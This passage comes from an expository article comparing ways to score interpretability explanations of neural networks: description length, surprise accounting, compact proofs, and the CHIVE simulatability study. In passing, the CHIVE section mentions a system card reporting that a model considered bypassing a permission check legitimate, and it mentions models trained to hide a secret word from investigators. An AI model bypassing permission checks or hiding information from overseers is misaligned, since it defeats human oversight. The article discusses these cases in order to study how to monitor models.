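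A serious researcher could run into a milder version of this problem. In the first four layers, the X model is accurate for nearly all inputs, so its strength is close to 1 even at a high threshold. But its only content there is that x is still separate, and it puts all the adding in a single unexplained step at the end.

One possible repair is to grade each model by its content before running the algorithm. The earlier table lists five things a layer might hold. If we treat these as equally likely, we can measure how far a result narrows them down:

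| Result | Possibilities left | Content in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The trivial model, or the one with 2(x + y + z), passes | 5 | 0 |
| Z passes | 2 | 1.3 |
| XY passes, and X and Y fail | 1 | 2.3 |

A graded measure would add up the content of the result for each input instead of counting inputs. The model with useless structure would score zero, and a set of results that identifies one stage of the calculation would score higher. The scores would still depend on the list of possibilities, which might leave out something a network does.

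### Predicting which model applies

The three-cell illustration gives a rule that anyone can apply to a new sum by looking at x, but the algorithm returns only a list of inputs for each model, compiled from the same swaps it uses to calculate accuracy. In the addition task, it holds back none of the 1,000 inputs. The alignment maps don't provide an independent check either. For the logic task, Pîslar and colleagues trained them on 4,096 swaps, the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs allow.

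The remedy is to derive a rule from some inputs and test it on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a later extension of the method. They look for sets of inputs, called buckets, where at least 98 per cent of pairs can be swapped successfully in both directions. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

They tried this on the hypothesis that a model retrieves an item from a list by its position. With lists of ten groups, only 24 per cent of all pairs could be swapped successfully, but the algorithm recovered the pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by hand, with a bucket made up mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last one. Li and colleagues then used two classifiers to select prompts for which the hypothesis should work:

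| What the classifier uses | Accuracy on the selected prompts | Pairs that swap successfully in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the group in the list | 90% | 81% |
| Features of the model's activations | 98% | 97% |

The second classifier is more accurate, but the first gives a rule that is much easier to understand. The claim that the model uses position for the first three groups and the last is narrower than the original hypothesis, and new prompts can still refute it.

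A classifier doesn't help if the bucket is uninformative. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language people speak in a city. Accuracy was only 14.3 per cent over all swaps, but about 98 per cent within a bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier reproduced these buckets with 90 per cent accuracy. But swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the answer, so a location with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude from the failed swaps between cities with different languages that the location doesn't represent language in general.

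### When the cells become a list

Swaps between cells are missing from the accuracy that Pîslar and colleagues calculate. Their definition often gives no usable prediction for such a swap anyway. If the replacement comes from an input in another cell, the variable has no value there to paste in. Each new cell therefore reduces the number of swaps that could refute the hypothesis:

| How 1,000 inputs are divided | Swaps that count | Share of all swaps |
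|---|---|---|
| One cell | 999,000 | 100% |
| Two equal cells | 499,000 | 50% |
| Ten equal cells | 99,000 | 10% |
| 500 cells of two inputs | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Strength is 1 in every row if all the cells have non-trivial models. In the last row, the hypothesis is little more than a list of pairs of inputs that happen to be interchangeable. The partitions in these experiments stayed fairly coarse because there were only a handful of candidate models, but the definition doesn't limit the number of cells.

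A researcher could discourage this by adding a penalty for each cell in the hypothesis, measured for example in bits, or by requiring the combined model to predict the results of swaps between cells. She could also drop the assumption that each input belongs to exactly one model, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did when they added up the contributions of three retrieval mechanisms on every prompt.

Replacing several cells with one better model is the most informative outcome. Li and colleagues show how to do this with a GPT-2 Small model that they trained to compute "(a and b) or c". Their first hypothesis, like the trivial model, contained only the output. It was almost perfectly accurate at the last position in the prompt, but at an earlier position it was right on only about 78 per cent of swaps.

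At the earlier position, the inputs fell into two buckets, depending on whether "a and b" was true or false. When it was false, the output was the same as c, so a location that tracked only c could be mistaken for one that held the whole answer. This split suggested that the hypothesis needed a variable for "a and b", and Li and colleagues used a map to find that variable almost perfectly at another location. They repeated the procedure on the new variable and found that it depended on a separate variable for a. The resulting model covers both buckets and could be false, since a network could get the same answers by computing "(a or c) and (b or c)".

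## Charging an explanation for its length and for what it leaves unexplained

A penalty for every bit needed to write a hypothesis down would count against a combined model with hundreds of cells, but if length were the only penalty, the least informative explanations would score best. Each condition a researcher deletes from "The model copies the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one" makes the hypothesis shorter and harder to refute, until all that remains is "the model outputs a token".

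The remedy is to charge for what an explanation leaves open as well. Imagine that a researcher knows a model's outputs and wants to send them to a colleague who has the prompts but not the model. She sends her explanation, followed by whatever else he needs to reconstruct every output exactly. This is a two-part code, and its length is

total = bits to state the explanation + bits to state the outputs, given the explanation

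Statisticians call the rule of choosing the explanation with the smallest total the minimum description length principle.

### A thousand prompts

Take the invented model from the earlier example again, with its vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 100 different tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the copying rule is right on 80 per cent of them. The lengths of the explanations are assumptions, except for the table, which needs 15.61 bits for each output:

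| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 10 | 15,610 | 15,620 |
| A table of all 1,000 outputs | 15,610 | 0 | 15,610 |
| Some context token | 30 | 6,644 | 6,674 |
| The copying rule | 200 | 3,844 | 4,044 |
| The copying rule, with "some context token" as a fallback | 230 | 2,048 | 2,278 |

For the copying rule, the researcher needs about 722 bits to tell her colleague which prompts the rule gets wrong, then 3,122 bits for the 200 outputs on those prompts. If she overconfidently gave the rule a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the total would be about 4,100 bits.

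The emptiest explanation and the most detailed one have almost the same total in bits, because the table only moves 15,610 bits from one column to the other. Either way, the colleague learns the outputs one at a time. Another 1,000 similar prompts would double both totals but add only 3,844 bits to the copying rule's total.

Breadth and specificity both contribute to this saving. The copying rule takes 190 bits more to state than "any token", but it saves 11.8 bits on each prompt, so the total saving exceeds the extra length after 17 prompts. An equally exact rule that covered only ten prompts would not be worth stating. A vaguer rule that saved just one bit per prompt could still be worth stating if it covered thousands of them.

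However, this calculation uses only the outputs, so describing the inside of the network doesn't improve an explanation's score. The fake version of the induction pattern, which hides the copying rule in its filling instructions, would score better than the real one because it uses no bits to describe attention heads. To reward a mechanism, a researcher has to require the explanation to also account for some facts about the network's internals.

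### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit data that contradict it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here k measures the complexity of explanation E. They call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this function, so no small edit to its wording improves the score. If both terms are in bits, hv is the negative of the total description length, and the copying rule scores −4,044.

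Suppose the copying rule fails on prompt 417, where the model outputs "laughed". A researcher could add an exception for that prompt. The exception would take 10 bits to pick out the prompt from 1,000 and 15.6 bits to name the token, but it would save only the 17.9 bits that this mistake adds under the original rule. It would therefore make the explanation worse by 7.7 bits. A short condition that corrected fifty mistakes would improve the explanation.

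A local maximum can still be a poor explanation. Deleting one entry from the table of outputs shortens it by 15.6 bits but leaves 15.6 more bits unexplained, so the table's score doesn't change. The table is hard to improve with such small edits, but its total in bits is almost four times that of the copying rule. Researchers therefore have to compare the totals of different explanations, as well as check that the one they prefer is hard to improve with small edits.

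### Sparse autoencoders as codes

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, can serve as a code for a network's activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a friend the active features for each token, along with a dictionary for turning them back into approximate activations. The features for one token take at most about

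active features × (bits for each feature's strength + log₂ of the dictionary's size)

For an existing GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 of its 25,000 features active, and 7 bits for each feature's strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but that must be a slip. Their formula adds 7 to the base-2 logarithm of the dictionary's size, which is 1,999, so the total should be 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by 7 instead.

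The autoencoder still has the shortest code, though by much less than the paper suggests. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, it also reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing. None of the figures includes the bits needed to send the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary takes about 154 million bits, and the autoencoder must encode about 39,000 tokens to save that many bits compared with sending the activations directly. A dictionary of every possible sequence would take more bits than it could ever save.

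Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits equally well. Those with very few active features and a large dictionary learned features that looked like whole digits from the data, while those with many active features and a small dictionary learned features that looked like fragments or points. The shortest descriptions used features that resembled pen strokes, which can appear in several different digits. One would hope for this kind of explanation, which falls between a list of examples and parts too small to mean anything. But the autoencoders were reconstructing images, so the experiment doesn't show that strokes play a role in any network that recognises digits.

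Researchers usually judge an autoencoder's simplicity by sparsity, preferring fewer active features. This can reward needless detail. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active on 10 per cent of tokens. An autoencoder could instead split them into three features that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both".

| How often A and B occur together | Bits per token with two features | Bits per token with three |
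|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens, as chance would predict | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of tokens | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The split increases sparsity in both rows, because one active feature replaces two whenever A and B occur together. It shortens the description only when the combination is common enough to justify a separate name.

Description length can also favour a more abstract feature. Suppose a code has one feature for whether a text is about an animal and, used only for those texts, another for whether the animal is a bird. This code needs fewer bits than one with separate features for birds and other animals. Sparsity would never favour the first code, because a text about a bird activates two features instead of one.

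A short code may still be unintelligible, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, applies a similar calculation to the structure of a network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces the method with a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The aim is to make this as unsurprising as possible at the lowest cost:

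total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

| What the explanation mentions | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noting that the final gate is an OR gate takes one bit and saves almost 150. In the first layer, wherever one half of the circuit has a NOT gate, the other half lacks one, and in later layers the NOT gates in the two halves match. Noting this for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. But wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together, these patterns make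 the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, so one half always outputs TRUE and the final OR gate does too.

"Always TRUE" would transmit the 256 outputs in far fewer than 23 bits, but it only restates the surprising fact and doesn't identify anything in the circuit that makes it likely. Surprise accounting gives an explanation credit for identifying features of the circuit, so it avoids the difficulty with the 1,000 prompts.

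ARC accepts a lookup table as good enough if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise. To decide when to stop looking for a better explanation, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

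An explanation can also save computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn explanations into proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They judge each explanation by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof needs.

In one experiment, 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, learned to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The proposed explanation is that the head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

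Without an explanation, there are two ways to prove something about the accuracy. One can run the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact figure, or do nothing and conclude that the accuracy is at least zero. "It uses attention to copy" is no help, because it doesn't allow the proof to skip a single sequence. Detailed claims do allow this:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
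|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the finding that attention depends on a number's size | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, the largest number is 40 and the last is 25. If the network is right on every sequence built from 40, 25 and at most one of the other two numbers, with 25 still last, then it is right on the original sequence too. The parts of the network that respond to the order of the numbers are few and have little effect, so the proof can assume the worst order without weakening its result much.

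The proof must assume that whatever the explanation doesn't cover is as harmful as possible. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Better knowledge improves the guarantee even when it saves no computation. A quick way to bound the sum of two quantities is to add the worst case of each, even if the two worst cases can't occur together. Gross and colleagues knew that some of these quantities hardly depended on one of their inputs, which let them split the sum more carefully. Without this step, the third proof would guarantee only 34.9 per cent and need about the same amount of computation.

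The guarantee was also stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. This is useful in a test because the proofs compared were about equally long, so the difference came from how well the explanation fitted the network.

### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

Compact proofs have helped settle a dispute over networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two and has to output the permutation that has the same effect as performing one after the other.

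*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes an algorithm for any finite group, a class of mathematical structures that includes permutations and addition on a clock face. In this algorithm, the network represents each input as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. This predicts a particular pattern of scores for each kind of matrix. In a network trained on permutations of five objects, two of these patterns explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest didn't increase the loss. The account is therefore very broad and makes exact predictions about outputs, but it doesn't explain how the neurons multiply the matrices when each one can only add its inputs and replace a negative total with zero.

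Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup but concluded differently, finding neurons that track where single objects go. Suppose a neuron tests whether an object that starts in place 1 ends in place 5. The first permutation moves the object from place 1 to some middle place, and the second fills place 5 from some middle place. The object ends in place 5 exactly when these two middle places are the same. The neuron assigns a different number to each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts the number for one middle place from the number for the other. A difference of zero means the object ends in place 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and ending places, identify the answer.

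This explains more about how the neurons work, but *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) points out that it doesn't specify the numbers. If two places had almost the same number, the total would also be close to zero for many wrong answers, and the network would perform badly.

Their own account fills this gap. In a typical circuit, all 25 neurons use the same numbers for the five places, and no pair of places is missing. The numbers must also sum to zero, which follows from the matrices Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one permutation has the form they describe if and only if both earlier observations hold for that neuron. The two teams had noticed different properties of the same neurons and disagreed about how the neurons work together.

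The unified account thus forbids more than either of its predecessors. It implies that the score for a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the correct one, so an idealised version of the network must do equally well on all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A proof can check this version on one pair, then calculate how far the real network could depart from it. Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks:

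| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The account of Stander and colleagues | 0% | Not reported in the main results |
| The unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the unified account is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the failures occurred because the neurons in a circuit didn't share the same numbers or because some pairs of places were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. The unified account is more specific than the earlier ones but covers fewer networks, since all 100 had the properties that the two earlier teams described.

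The unified account also explains why networks in the earlier results learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to the account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common type and 100 for the rare one. This difference in frequency was already known, so explaining it is weaker evidence than a new prediction would have been.

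A guarantee of 0 per cent isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn Stander and colleagues' account into a proof, and they admit their assumptions may have been needlessly harsh. Intervention tests, by contrast, were too lenient. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't be working as the earlier account described, the effects were in the same direction as before.

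### One algorithm for clocks and pizzas

Modular addition, which takes the remainder after dividing a + b by n, has produced a similar variety of explanations. Researchers have found networks that place the numbers around a circle and add their angles (the clock circuit), and others that take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle (the pizza circuit).

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both circuits carry out one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but the theorem guarantees that only one number, 10, does both. In the networks, each neuron responds to its input in a wave, and the neuron's frequency is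 the number of times that wave repeats around the circle. Neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to a group of numbers, and several frequencies together identify it.

For a prime n, the circle doesn't divide into equal groups, so McCracken and colleagues use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that are neighbours when the circle is traversed in steps of a fixed size. Their definition restricts the size of these sets so little that a set can contain every number on the circle. They also prove that any neuron with the right kind of wave must respond to such a set. Finding approximate cosets in a network therefore adds no evidence beyond finding the waves.

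The account has other predictions that could fail. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of 0.9 and a fraction of 0.1, six frequencies are enough when n is 100, and nine are enough when n is 10,000. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on clocks of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. In most of their tests, they could replace the neurons with idealised waves without reducing accuracy, although later layers of transformers needed a wider choice of waves.

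The formula gives a sufficient number of frequencies, not the number a network will learn. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for the inputs) learn about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding embeddings or more layers reduces this number so sharply.

The abstract account also can't predict which inputs make a frequency uninformative, because that depends on which circuit the network uses. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and doesn't point towards any answer, so a pizza circuit gets no information from that frequency. A clock circuit doesn't have this problem.

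McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm extends to every group, citing Stander and colleagues' work on permutations, but they haven't tested the groups in between. A broader definition would also have to specify what counts as a neighbour before anyone examines the neurons. Otherwise, almost any set of inputs could qualify.

### Which language, and how large a model

All these scores depend on what someone chooses to count. The copying rule takes 200 bits in one language, but it might take 8 in a language with a single word for "the token that followed the last occurrence". A researcher who invented a language after seeing the outputs could even give the whole table of outputs a one-letter name. That would only move the 15,610 bits into the definition of that letter, so she should either count the length of her definitions or fix the language before seeing the outputs.

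Switching between two general-purpose programming languages can change the length of an explanation by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. This matters little when the totals being compared are far apart. The copying rule would lose to "any token" only if it took more than 11,776 bits to state. But the pattern of NOT gates improved ARC's total by less than a tenth of a bit, and counting a slightly different number of bits for each pair would reverse that result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish counting the entities in an explanation, measuring its length and finding the shortest program that generates it. They note that such measures can rank explanations differently and consider it an open question which one suits interpretability.

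Compact proofs have a harder problem, because their guarantees quickly become useless as the unexplained parts of a network accumulate. This happened even with the one-head transformers. The matrix that determines their attention has one component about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof can ignore the others with little effect on its guarantee. But that matrix is the product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately to save computation, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Multiplying the matrices out would have solved this, but it required the computation they wanted to avoid. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that getting informative guarantees for much larger models was an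 unsolved problem.

ARC doubts that better explanations will solve this problem, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction, including those nobody has reason to expect. Mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer. ARC proposes to reason about networks the same way, assuming there is no further structure until somebody points it out. Its estimates for the transformers that pick the largest number were much closer to their true accuracy than the guarantees were. But such an estimate can be wrong if researchers have missed something, so it doesn't protect against false explanations as a proof does. According to *Heuristic explanations*, Shallow Review's summary of this research, the current goal is to certify that these estimates are at least as accurate as those obtained by running the network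 on a sample of inputs.

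## Scoring an explanation by the predictions it adds

Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps anyone predict the network. They ask a predictor, which may be a person or another model, what the network will do in new cases. Then they supply the explanation and ask again:

predictive gain = score with the explanation − score without it

The explanation "It predicts the next token" gets no credit, because it gives the predictor no reason to change any answer. Subtracting the score without the explanation avoids crediting the explanation for answers the predictor would have gotten right anyway. Researchers compare a probe's results with those from a network with random weights for the same reason.

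*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) divides the test into two phases. In the first, the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a different question about the same text, and predicts how the model will answer the new question. In the second, the predictor repeats the task with the same information plus an explanation of the model's original answer.

### Counterfactual simulatability

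In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reader could use a language model's explanation of its own answer to infer how it would answer related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model writes that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslims and pork isn't commonly eaten there. This explanation implies that pork belly should also be hard to find, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't.

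Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality, using only related questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Precision is the share of these questions that the model answers as its explanation implies, which differs from the Bayesian measure of the same name. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to more varied questions.

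On yes-or-no questions that required several reasoning steps, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 per cent when it wrote them before answering and 84 per cent when it wrote them afterwards. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision. Generality didn't correlate with precision either, so the broader explanations were about as reliable as the narrower ones on the questions they covered.

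A vacuous explanation implies no answers, so its precision is undefined. This is better than a perfect score, but precision still doesn't measure how much an explanation adds. Across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, average precision was 79.8 per cent, and the models answered 75.9 per cent of the original questions correctly. A reader who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct answer might have predicted the models' answers almost as well, although the related questions could have been easier or harder than the originals.

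### How CHIVE finds and tests behaviours

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compare predictions with and without help from interpretability tools, using behaviours that occur in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), was developed through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It uses language models to find unexpected behaviour in a target model and test possible causes:

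1. The target model responds 30 times to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same in all later experiments.
3. Claude edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour has changed. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments, some of them to rule out rival explanations.
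4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support Claude's explanation, and only investigations with an average rating of at least 8 out of 10 go forward.

One investigation concerned a short JavaScript function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B usually said that the range was 2 to 9. Claude tried these edits, among others:

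| Edit to the prompt | Responses that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93% |
| Add a comment on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename only "max", as "a" | 17% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |

Claude proposed that names suggesting the ends of a range lead Gemma to ignore the arithmetic. This explanation is broader than one limited to "max" and "min", and it could have been wrong in several ways. For example, the error might have disappeared when Claude removed the rest of the program.

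The explanation concerns Gemma's behaviour and doesn't identify any part of the network. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions using only the measured results of the edits, and don't assume that Claude's explanations are correct.

Karvonen and colleagues take up to four claims from each investigation, each predicting that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard those in between. The false claims are plausible because Claude chose to test them. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after they balanced true and false claims and filtered out vague mechanisms, results that didn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once.

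### Three tools and no gain

The predictor in the main experiments was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline it had no other information. In the other conditions, it could make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
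- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder, with a written label for each feature

The predictor could read the target model's activations but could not change them or the prompt, because changing either could come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

The score was the probability that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors:

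| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. This also held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the unfiltered claims. Karvonen and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better ways to use the tools, but it found none.

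The baseline scores were well below 1, so the baseline predictor couldn't reliably infer the answers from the conversation alone. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before responding, and Karvonen and colleagues looked separately at the claims about which the baseline predictor was unsure. The predictor scored 0.78 on those claims, and the tools still didn't help. But some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much improvement was possible.

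The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but rarely connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 true claims about Gemma and found that the causal connection was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three.

The autoencoder's output was sometimes misleading. When a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in the description of another tool. The autoencoder's output described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

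The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and asked an investigator to find it. The word can show up in the model's activations without appearing in the prompt, so it stands out. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can already read it.

In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for system cards, the reports developers publish about their models' capabilities and safety. A system card might report that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it considered doing so illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive when they rest on these tools. They still think the tools can be useful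 for detecting what a model represents internally, which CHIVE doesn't test directly.

### How the test cases affect the score

The choice of test cases can favour a narrow explanation, a unifying one or even a vacuous one. To see how, suppose a predictor has to answer yes-or-no questions about Gemma's behaviour. Without an explanation, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It then receives one of three explanations, with invented effects:

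- "Gemma predicts the next token" leaves every probability at 0.5.
- "Gemma misjudges randomNum because of its parameter names" raises the probability of the right answer to 0.99 on questions about that function.
- "Gemma trusts the names in a program more than its arithmetic" leads the predictor to give one answer a probability of 0.8 on any question about named parts of a program. That answer is normally right 80 per cent of the time.

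If we measure the gain as the base-2 logarithm of the new probability of the right answer divided by the old one, the totals are:

| Test cases | Next token | randomNum only | Names in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 varied questions, of which 10 are about randomNum and 400 about names in programs, including those 10 | 0 bits | 9.9 bits | 111 bits |
| 100 questions about randomNum | 0 bits | 98.6 bits | 27.8 bits |
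| 100 exceptions to the general claim, none about randomNum | 0 bits | 0 bits | −132 bits |

The unifying explanation scores highest on the varied questions because its one statement helps with 400 of them, while the narrow one scores highest when every question is about its subject. On the exceptions, the vacuous explanation scores higher than the unifying one because it never leads the predictor to a wrong answer.

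A researcher should therefore choose the cases before seeing the explanations, and choose cases that resemble the situations in which people will use the explanations. Chen and colleagues accept that their results depend on the questions they used, and suggest that users and developers decide which kinds of questions matter to them.

CHIVE's selection rules favour causes with large effects on common behaviour. A general tendency that changed the frequency of a thousand behaviours by 20 points each would produce no true claims, because Karvonen and colleagues discard changes between 15 and 50 points. CHIVE also does not reward unification, since a tool can give a different output for every claim. To measure unification, a researcher would have to give the predictor one fixed statement for all cases.

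### Strong and weak predictors

A predictor that already knows the answer gains nothing from even a correct explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors of different abilities. The explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone, and the explanations contained confident details that were often wrong.

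Strong models can also guess many causes from the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

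A gain of zero can therefore mean either that the explanation is empty or that the predictor could already infer its content. Testing several predictors helps distinguish these cases. An explanation that improves a weak predictor's answers has some content, even if a stronger predictor could infer that content without it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so the study found no evidence that either model used information about its own workings that the other lacked.

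### Deriving a risky prediction from a broad claim

Some broad claims seem to add no predictions until somebody works out their consequences. One is that in-context learning, here meaning learning a pattern from examples in the prompt, is Bayesian inference. This claim is hard to refute from a single answer, because one can usually find a prior that would make the answer reasonable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence that holds for any prior.

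It applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of a coin. Given the tosses so far, a Bayesian must give the next toss the same probability of heads as any later toss:

P(next toss is heads | data) = P(kth toss from now is heads | data), for every k

This is the martingale property. It implies that a model can't, on average, change its prediction by making up more data. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 6 of 8 tosses. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely gives heads a probability of 7/10 on the next toss. If she imagines that toss, her probability for the one after it rises to 8/11 when she imagines heads and falls to 7/11 when she imagines tails. The average is still

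0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

A model that put too much weight on its own last output might move to 0.8 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Its average prediction would be 0.74, which violates the property even though each prediction looks sensible.

Falck and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a series of observations and had them generate more. They then compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model:

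| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses, then 25 generated | Most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| 50 coin tosses, then 100 generated | Violations were more frequent |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve, then 50 generated | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property |
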